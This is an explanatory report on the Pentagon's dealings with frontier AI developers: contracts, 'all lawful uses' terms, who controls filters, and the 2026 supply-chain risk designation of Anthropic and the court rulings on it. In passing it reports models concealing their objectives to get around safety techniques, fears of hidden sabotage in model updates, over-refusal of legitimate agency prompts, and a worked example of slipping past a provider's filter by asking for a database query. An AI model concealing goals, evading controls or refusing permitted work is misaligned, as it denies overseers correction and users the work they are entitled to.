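# How frontier AI developers and the national-security state depend on and pressure each other

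## The companies, the agencies and what each needs from the other

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, now part of SpaceX, which makes Grok. Since 2024 American defense and intelligence agencies have adopted these models for office work, sorting intelligence and supporting military operations. The companies in turn need things governments control, such as security clearances and permission to sell abroad. One of these relationships turned openly hostile in 2026, when the Department of Defense shut Anthropic out of its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude.

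"National-security state" covers a government's defense, intelligence and security agencies, and the officials and laws that direct them. "The Pentagon" means the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, although only Congress can change its legal name. Some of the largest American intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, are part of the Pentagon, but the CIA is not. Other governments also buy frontier AI models, but most of the contracts, statutes and court rulings that have become public are American.

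### Leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another party's choice by giving or withholding something it needs, or by threatening to harm it. For example, suppose a village hotel buys its bread from the only bakery within an hour's drive. The hotel can press for a lower price because it accounts for half of the bakery's sales, and the baker can press for a higher one because the hotel has no other supplier nearby. How hard each can push depends on how quickly the other could find a replacement. If a second bakery opens, the first baker loses leverage even though nobody has made a threat.

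Governments buy AI developers' products and also write and enforce the rules developers must follow. They can therefore harm a developer in ways unrelated to their purchases, roughly as a hotel owner who chairs the local food-licensing council could harm the baker who supplies her bread.

### What a frontier model is, and how an agency gets one

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A model can drop off the frontier within months as more capable ones appear. A model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. Developers of the leading commercial models usually keep the weights to themselves and let customers send requests over a network. For government customers, they often train or configure a separate version,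 called a government variant, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov. These variants normally come with a usage policy, the developer's contractual rules on what customers may not do with the model.

An agency can buy directly from a developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed separate contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, which The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for work ranging from logistics to "warfighting." A Pentagon program named Tradewinds can speed up purchases. A company submits a video of up to five minutes, and once evaluators accept it, officials can award a contract without the usual competition, sometimes in less than a week,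 according to Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all take part, though none has confirmed that its current contract came through the program.

Developers can also reach agencies through cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power and can host a model in data centers the government has already approved. The agency then adds the model to an existing account.

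Often, though, agencies use a model through another company's product. Palantir, a data-analysis company, operates the Maven Smart System, a platform on which the Pentagon organizes intelligence. Ubirata Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic* relays a BBC account in which former officials and contractors described how Maven was used. Analysts called up satellite images and drone footage and fed them to large language models, which helped to identify targets and drafted summaries for people higher in the chain of command. Claude was deeply integrated into the platform. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such integration makes a model slow and difficult to remove. Palantir also stands between the developer and the people using the model, who may deal only with Palantir, and it can put a different developer's model behind the same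 screen.

### Accreditation and clearance

Accreditation is the government's approval of a particular computing environment for data of a particular sensitivity. The Pentagon grades cloud environments by "Impact Level." Level 5 (IL5) is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). IL6 covers information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Secret is the level between confidential and top secret. IL7 covers even more sensitive work.

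A facility clearance is the government's approval for a company, rather than its computers, to hold classified information and do classified work. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, and the government reviews its foreign ownership and senior managers before agreeing. Staff who handle the material also need personal clearances. The process takes time, and the government can later withdraw its approval. A developer can shorten the process by working through a contractor that already has its approvals, as Anthropic did with Palantir.

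### Who supplies whom

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use." The official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, presents all eight as leading frontier AI companies, but only OpenAI, Google and xAI are established frontier developers. NVIDIA is mainly a chip maker, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter here mainly as hosts for models and data. Reflection, which builds open-source models, is a startup backed by NVIDIA (Breaking Defense, 2026).

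The other main channel is GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for a workforce of more than three million. By the time of the May release, 1.3 million people had used it.

**Suppliers to the Pentagon, as of December 2026**

| Company | Channel | Unclassified side (up to IL5) | Classified side (IL6 and IL7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Direct contracts; Palantir's Maven | On GenAI.mil since August 2026 | Agreement of May 2026; in use on Maven |
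| Google (Gemini) | Direct contracts; Google's own cloud | On GenAI.mil since December 2025 | Agreement of May 2026 |
| xAI, part of SpaceX (Grok) | Direct contracts; Palantir's Maven | On GenAI.mil since August 2026 | Agreement of May 2026, in SpaceX's name; in use on Maven |
| Reflection | Direct agreement | Not on GenAI.mil at the end of August | Agreement of May 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Direct agreement; chips | Not on GenAI.mil at the end of August | Agreement of May 2026 |
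| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle | Cloud hosting, including other companies' models | Cloud services; no model on GenAI.mil at the end of August | Agreements of May 2026 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Shut out; formerly a direct contract and Palantir's Maven | Never joined GenAI.mil; sells to civilian agencies | Removed by early October 2026 |

An agreement in the last column does not prove that soldiers or analysts are using the product. The Pentagon said in May that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their systems. The evidence of actual use is strongest for ChatGPT and Grok. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, said both were running on Maven, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

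Anthropic's row needs the most care because it is unclear whether the Pentagon still uses Claude. Anthropic says it was the first frontier company on the government's classified networks, in June 2024. In September 2026 Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other vendors. The BBC's sources said Claude was still helping with operations related to Iran until about a week before the Pentagon declared that it had stopped. Asked on CNBC on November 20 whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His answer doesn't rule out other uses. Infobae found Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon's AI office still listed as in force in October, but an entry in a contract register is weak evidence that anyone is using the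 model.

Outside the Pentagon, Anthropic is still selling to the government. On October 27 it announced a discount agreement with the General Services Administration, the civilian government's purchasing agency. Agencies can buy directly, through resellers and, eventually, through the large cloud platforms, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The deal includes environments for sensitive but unclassified work. Anthropic says around 500 federal, state and local organizations use its products, a figure nobody outside the company has checked.

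Much less is public about the intelligence agencies. The clearest statement comes from Anthropic's founders, who wrote in the company's IPO prospectus that it already works with the federal government, states and US allies in areas that include "intelligence collection." The passage, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), does not name an agency. So a developer can be off the Pentagon's networks and still do intelligence work for some government, and outsiders cannot tell which one or on what terms.

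### What the state needs

The agencies' first need is capability, and they buy frontier models because they do not train their own. One anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. This is only one person's account, and the official blamed the Pentagon's setup (no AI agents, no link to the inbox) as much as the models on offer. Still, it shows how far government users can lag behind the commercial product even after a purchase.

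The agencies need updates because the lead among AI developers changes so often. Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model," whoever made it, because that model might fall behind. This problem is called vendor lock-in, in which a customer can't change supplier without high cost, delay or loss of capability. The Pentagon has responded by signing up several suppliers. Updates also create a worry, because a company could use them to alter a model in ways the agencies don't want. That possibility influenced the federal appeals court that upheld one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

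Staff expertise is harder to buy from a second supplier. The contracts The Intercept obtained commit the developers to work closely with military users on how to apply the models. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The military gains skills it lacks, and the engineers learn what it wants before the public does.

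Finally, the state wants early warning of what the next models will be able to do. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a critical commentary, quotes contract language under which the companies help with risk forecasting "to avoid strategic surprise." Michael gave an example in May, when he described Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and patching software vulnerabilities, as "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. At the time, his own department was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

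### What the companies need

So far, the largest developers get only a small share of their revenue directly from the Pentagon. The 2025 contracts had a ceiling of $200 million each. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Developers are more exposed indirectly, because companies that work for the Pentagon are also their customers and may have to avoid a supplier that the Pentagon has excluded. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Clearances also affect sales, because a developer without them has to reach classified customers through a contractor that holds them.

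Private firms supply most chips and electric power, but governments decide on data center permits, grid connections and where chips may go. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Amazon and SpaceX are both on the Pentagon's classified list, so two of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the department that has excluded Anthropic. There is no public evidence that either supplier has acted on those reasons.

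Developers also need export permission. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on one of Anthropic's most powerful models, and Semafor reported that a key product was off the market while company staff hurried to Washington to negotiate. Fortune (2026) reported that the following Monday the Pentagon announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The two events show that officials can put heavy pressure on a developer through its commercial sales, whatever happens to its defense contracts.

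Companies and the government both need protection from theft. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* recounts the company's warning to investors about break-ins by nation-states and insiders who might take a job under a false identity. A company can hire good security staff, but it has no spy service to warn it of attackers. Every developer also needs officials to leave some of their regulatory powers unused. Anthropic's prospectus records that the Pentagon suggested it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make the company drop its limits. Such a suggestion can put pressure on a company even if no order follows.

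### The decisions at stake

Dependence on the state could affect three decisions that a developer makes about safety. One is whether to refuse a use. Anthropic refused two, the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which have become known as its red lines. The Pentagon held that it must be free to use software it buys for "all lawful purposes." Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the department has also asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates." The department has a serious case, since a commander cannot easily plan around a tool that may decline a lawful order. The developer argues that it knows better than the buyer where its model fails, and that the law has not yet caught up with what such models make possible.

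Another question is whether to slow down. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards or pauses that particular dangerous capabilities trigger. The Indian Express, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, so a developer does sometimes choose to wait. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same document to mean that Anthropic will not undertake a longer slowdown alone and wants the whole industry to move together. A government that counts on the next model for military advantage could make such coordination harder, or could be the only body able to enforce it.

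The last decision is whether to publish a safety finding. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It had to inform investors and consider securities law. If its staff had discovered the same thing during classified work for an agency, the company would have needed the government's permission to publish it.

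These decisions would all come at once in a crisis. A developer might find that a model it has just trained can break into well-defended networks, that a foreign service has copied the weights, or that the model no longer stays within its controls. The company may want to shut the model down while an agency wants to keep using it, or officials may want it shut down while the company hesitates over the cost. One question is whether a government could compel the developer to hand over the model, change it or stop. Anthropic lists nationalization among its political risks. Another question is whether a government could protect a developer that chose to stop, by guarding the weights and holding its rivals to the same pause.

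## Reading the contract: who decides what a model may be used for

A developer that wants to refuse a military use has to do so mostly before delivery, because once a model runs on a classified network, the developer may never learn what people ask it. The contract therefore matters a great deal, and not only its list of forbidden uses. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data*, a guide for companies negotiating these deals, advises working out early where the system will run and where its prompts, outputs and logs will end up. These details also help show who really decides how the model is used, since a developer can't enforce a limit if it can't see a breach.

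### Where a limit can sit

A limit written into the contract stays in force after delivery, and a court can enforce it. But the developer has to find out about a breach first, and in classified work the agency holds most of the evidence. The usual remedy, termination, is also blunt and comes only after the prohibited use has happened. OpenAI, explaining its own Pentagon agreement, said it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms.

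Developers can also train a model to decline certain requests. The tendency is part of the weights, so it goes wherever the model goes, and both sides can test for it before delivery. But trained refusals are imprecise, and anyone who holds the weights can weaken them with further training. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners had to fix the problem, and government lawyers later cited the episode against the company.

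The Pentagon wants models to refuse fewer requests, but it is unclear whether its final contract with OpenAI includes a clause on "minimal refusal rates." Biddle obtained a version of the contract, numbered P00003, that contains the clause. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day. OpenAI says the clause comes from an earlier draft and that the department agreed to remove it. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then within hours told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's account is right until the department settles which text is final.

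Filters, which developers also call classifiers, are separate programs that read prompts and answers and can block them. They work only while they are running, so the decision about what a model may be used for belongs to whoever can switch them off. Buyers want to know what a filter blocks. Pentagon guidance issued in October 2026 lets purchasing officials ask vendors about content moderation, safeguards and acceptable-use policies, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The guidance carries out a White House rule against ideological bias in AI. That rule does not cover national security systems, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* notes, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon's guidance does.

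Where the model runs largely determines who controls the filters. If requests go to the developer's own data center, the developer can read them, update the filters or cut the customer off. If the developer hands over a copy to run on a government network, it may not be able to do any of this. The word "cloud" in a contract doesn't show which arrangement applies, because a cloud provider can host a model on servers that the developer cannot reach. The terms on who has administrator access and who can read the logs are more informative.

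A developer can also place employees with security clearances inside the agency. They may notice misuse that no filter would catch, but they see only the work the agency shows them, and the agency can send them away. If they find something wrong, secrecy rules stop them from telling the public and may stop them from telling managers who lack a clearance.

### What Anthropic could still control in Claude Gov

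Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain produced the most detailed public account of a developer's position after it delivers a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives this account in a statement of facts that the government mostly did not dispute.

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it, and the usage policy. In Claude Gov, the safeguards can only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. A deployed Claude Gov model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, the company must train a replacement. Before approving the replacement for operations, cloud providers and the Pentagon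 test it with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behavior with that of other models and people. Anthropic answers questions but doesn't run or supervise these tests.

Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but still ruled out the two red-line uses. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

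These facts undercut the government's original complaint. Emil Michael had written in March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A narrower worry remains that a supplier could hide something in the next delivery that tests would miss, because tests only sample a model's behavior. That worry helped the Pentagon in the appeals court in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, as Business Today reported. But any model the buyer cannot fully inspect carries the same risk. On its own, Anthropic could only decline to supply the next version.

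### The January 2026 memorandum

In the fall of 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. It wanted to replace them with a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned that demand into a general rule. In a strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." The memorandum can't by itself change a contract that a company has already signed, but under it Pentagon negotiators may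 no longer accept limits on lawful use. Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves testers little time to find the problems that the Pentagon feared from Anthropic.

The phrase moves the decision from the developer to the law, and in practice to the officials who interpret it. The Constitution and acts of Congress bind the Pentagon whether or not a contract mentions them. Department policies constrain it less, because the department writes them and can change them. The memorandum creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute.

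On June 5, President Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), telling agencies to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects these principles to become contract requirements. If they do, a developer will struggle to justify a filter of its own that can block military requests.

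### What is public about each agreement

OpenAI has published more than any other supplier. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes clauses from the deal the company reached in late February and amended on March 2, alongside the company's own explanations, which are important to distinguish from the clauses themselves.

The quoted clauses allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes." They also provide that it will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The March addition bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information," meaning data bought from private companies.

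Other protections appear only in OpenAI's description and not in the published clauses, though the contract may well contain them. The company says that the deployment is cloud-only, that it keeps "full discretion" over its filters, and that cleared OpenAI staff will be "in the loop." It also says that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

OpenAI also claims that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons laws even if those laws later change. The published text gives this only weak support. It dates only one document, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and does so in a sentence about testing. The limit on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, and Trump's June memorandum ordered a new version of the 2023 directive within 90 days. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*,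 Howard and Versweyveld (2026) point to the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law." "Applicable law" ordinarily means the law in force when someone uses the system.

Google's agreement of late April is harder to assess because its full details are classified. The Information first reported the terms, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* traces some of them to an anonymous source. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites another source who confirmed that the deal covers "all lawful use." MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes a passage under which the system "should not" be put to two uses, mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons, followed by the words "without appropriate human oversight and control." According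 to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help modify its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

"Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's March clause. The words about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case mass surveillance would be acceptable with a person in charge. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions."

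The classified-network agreements with xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have no published contract text. The Pentagon's May 1 release, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*, uses the phrase "lawful operational use" for all three. Company announcements can give just as little detail. Oracle (2026) described its own agreement of the same day as "for lawful use" and quoted no clause. In September Biddle had partly redacted papers from xAI's earlier deal of July 2025, but the only contract he had for a classified deployment was OpenAI's, and he was still waiting for the other companies' contracts.

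**What is known of the terms**

| Supplier | Source of the terms | Permitted use | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Who controls the filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Gov, before its exclusion) | Court findings | The usage policy's permitted uses | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | No blocking filter; Anthropic cannot see the risk scores |
| OpenAI | Clauses the company published, plus its own summary | All lawful purposes | No deliberate domestic surveillance, including with bought data; human control of weapons where law or policy requires it | OpenAI, by its own account |
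| Google | Press reports of a classified contract | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" be used for either without appropriate human oversight | Google, which must make changes at the government's request |
| xAI, Microsoft, Amazon (classified agreements) | Pentagon release | Lawful operational use | None published | Not public |

### Whether officials or developers should decide

The government's case rests mainly on accountability. A general answers to the defense secretary, who answers to the president, who answers to voters, while a chief executive answers to a board. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a chain of command running "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter." On this view, an unelected supplier is making military policy when it forbids lawful uses.

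Red lines set by suppliers also raise practical problems. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer would have to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of an operation. If each supplier had its own red lines, the military would also have to follow several sets of private rules.

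However, a condition in a contract is a weak veto, because a buyer who dislikes it can go elsewhere. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon was free to do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude, and Hegseth told the company that he had "many other vendors to choose from."

Anthropic makes one argument about the law and another about reliability. On the law, Amodei wrote that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address." Much surveillance law governs how agencies collect information. Until recently, people were partly protected because no agency had enough staff to read everything it could obtain. A model can remove that protection without anyone breaking a rule. The Pentagon can fairly answer that Congress should update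 the law, but Axios found in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. Until Congress passes such limits, "all lawful uses" includes uses the law failed to anticipate.

Anthropic argued partly from reliability. It judged Claude unfit for lethal autonomous warfare and warned that, in surveillance work, Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. This argument weakens as models improve, and the Pentagon runs its own tests. If a later Claude passed them, Anthropic would have to rely on its other stated reason, that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values." The objection to unelected executives setting such limits is strongest against that reason.

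The government has the better claim to the final decision. The case for "all lawful uses" as a sufficient limit is weaker, because officials often interpret the law in secret and the people affected seldom find out.

### One request under each contract

Suppose an intelligence officer at a regional military command has a year of location records for two million phones in one American city, collected by phone apps and sold by a data broker. She suspects that a foreign spy service is recruiting workers at the city's port, so she asks a model to find every phone that was there at night and work out where its owner lives. Nearly all the owners are Americans who have done nothing wrong. But defense agencies have taken the view that they don't need a warrant for data they buy, and she has a foreign-intelligence purpose. A contract that limits the model to "lawful" uses might therefore allow her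 request, though a court could disagree.

With Claude Gov, before Anthropic's exclusion, the request would probably have breached the ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Unless the model declined, the request could still have gone ahead, and Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it, because it would not have seen the prompt or any risk score. Under the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic rejected, the request might not have been a breach.

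OpenAI's February wording prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The officer could have replied that a search of one city for one purpose is constrained, and that information sold openly is not private. The March amendment rules out most of that argument because it names purchased data, and her request looks like deliberate tracking. But the clause covers only intentional surveillance, so she could still argue that she meant to find foreign agents and that any surveillance of Americans was incidental. According to OpenAI, if she worked for the NSA, she could not use the system without a new agreement.

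OpenAI's filters might catch the request if the company really does run them. But the officer could avoid showing the model any records by asking it to write a database search for phones near a certain place after dark, then running the search herself on a government computer. Her request would look like an ordinary programming question.

Under Google's reported terms, the request probably goes through, because an officer who reviews the results could count as "appropriate human oversight." If a Google filter did block her, the government could ask the company to adjust it. Under the classified agreements with xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, no published term would stop her, although an unpublished one might. Trump's June memorandum bars every national-security agency from "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance." EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing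 Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses that language as lip service. The ban leaves the government's lawyers to decide whether her search is lawful. By its own terms, the memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so the phones' owners could not rely on it in court.

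## Excluding a supplier: the supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon could have simply stopped buying from Anthropic when it disliked the company's terms, but it went further and designated the company a supply-chain risk. This formal finding lets officials exclude a company's products from the department's purchases and from the work other companies do for the department. Officials normally reserve the label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, as Freedom Bunker notes, whereas Anthropic is an American company that had openly refused a contract term. Anthropic sued in two courts, and one ruled for the company and the other for the Pentagon.

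### From negotiation to blacklisting

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's August order in the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public chronology. Until the talks went wrong, the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as a safe supplier. Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when Anthropic's usage policy already contained both red lines. The government's records show no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the last days of February 2026.

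After the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" in the fall of 2025, Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft clauses from December 4 to March 4. Both men stayed polite in private. On January 15 Amodei explained his proposed limits in detail and wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. Public statements that month were harsher. Amodei published a long essay calling for a "hard line" against AI abuses within democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

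During these months, an Anthropic executive, whom Michael did not name, asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability or the raid's legality or morality. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop Claude's use. Michael still cited the question later as a reason to distrust the company.

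On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Heck's account is the only detailed one, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses." If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without limits.

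Judge Lin later treated the two threats as inconsistent, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. They aren't strictly contradictory, since a department can badly need a product and still fear what its maker might do. But officials who thought Anthropic might sabotage its own models would have had little reason to force it to deliver more of them.

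Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the access the department wanted.

President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and directing his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct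 any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, that would have forced Amazon, which hosts Claude and also sells to the Pentagon, to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Within hours, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. None of these civilian agencies had itself found a security problem.

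On Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post, Michael finished the four-page memo that contains the government's whole written rationale. He wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had escalated into an unacceptable threat. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and claimed that it had sought a role in approving operations. He also accused the company of using the talks for public relations, becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioning a use of Claude that its existing terms allowed. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4.

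On the morning of March 4, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as a hostile party. Anthropic sued on March 9.

### Two statutes and their definitions

Hegseth used two laws at once, which is why two courts became involved. The older one, Section 3252, dates from the defense authorization act for 2011. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got into classified Pentagon networks through malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. Just Security describes it as a narrow power to override normal contracting rules to protect the most sensitive military systems. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), also covers civilian agencies.

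**The two exclusion statutes**

| | Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, "maliciously" adding an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert[ing]" a national-security system | Sabotage, "maliciously" adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a covered IT product |
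| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same two findings |
| Steps before exclusion | Consultation with procurement officials; under Pentagon rules, a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence; an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, unless an urgent national-security interest justifies acting first |
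| Reach | National-security systems, including parts that contractors supply for them | Covered technology in an agency's purchases, including contractors' work for that agency |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, by petition within 60 days of notice |

Under Section 3252, a supplier also can't challenge a determination in a bid protest or in federal court if the secretary restricts its disclosure. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this bar. The Pentagon filed its entire record on the public docket, and Judge Lin ruled on the merits.

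A hypothetical truck supplier shows how the definitions differ. The company sells the army trucks with a device that caps their speed at 60 miles an hour, discloses the cap in its brochure, and won't remove the device. It is hard to call this company an adversary that is subverting the trucks, so Section 3252 would not apply. But under FASCSA the company is "any person," and the device changes how the trucks work, so the army's case depends on whether the company has "manipulated" its own trucks.

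What each law covers therefore depends largely on whether it says "adversary" or "any person", but also on what "manipulate" means. If "manipulate" implies bad faith, neither law covers the honest truck maker. If it only means deliberate control over how something works, FASCSA covers any supplier that builds a restriction into its product.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Judge Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The Pentagon was free to change suppliers, so she considered whether its other actions were legal.

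Judge Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The government argued that Anthropic's "hostile public statements" and its question about the military operation showed that it might turn to sabotage. According to a Lawfare account, the government also feared that the company might hide guardrails in its products to enforce its private morality. She found no evidence that Anthropic would go from open disagreement to secret sabotage.

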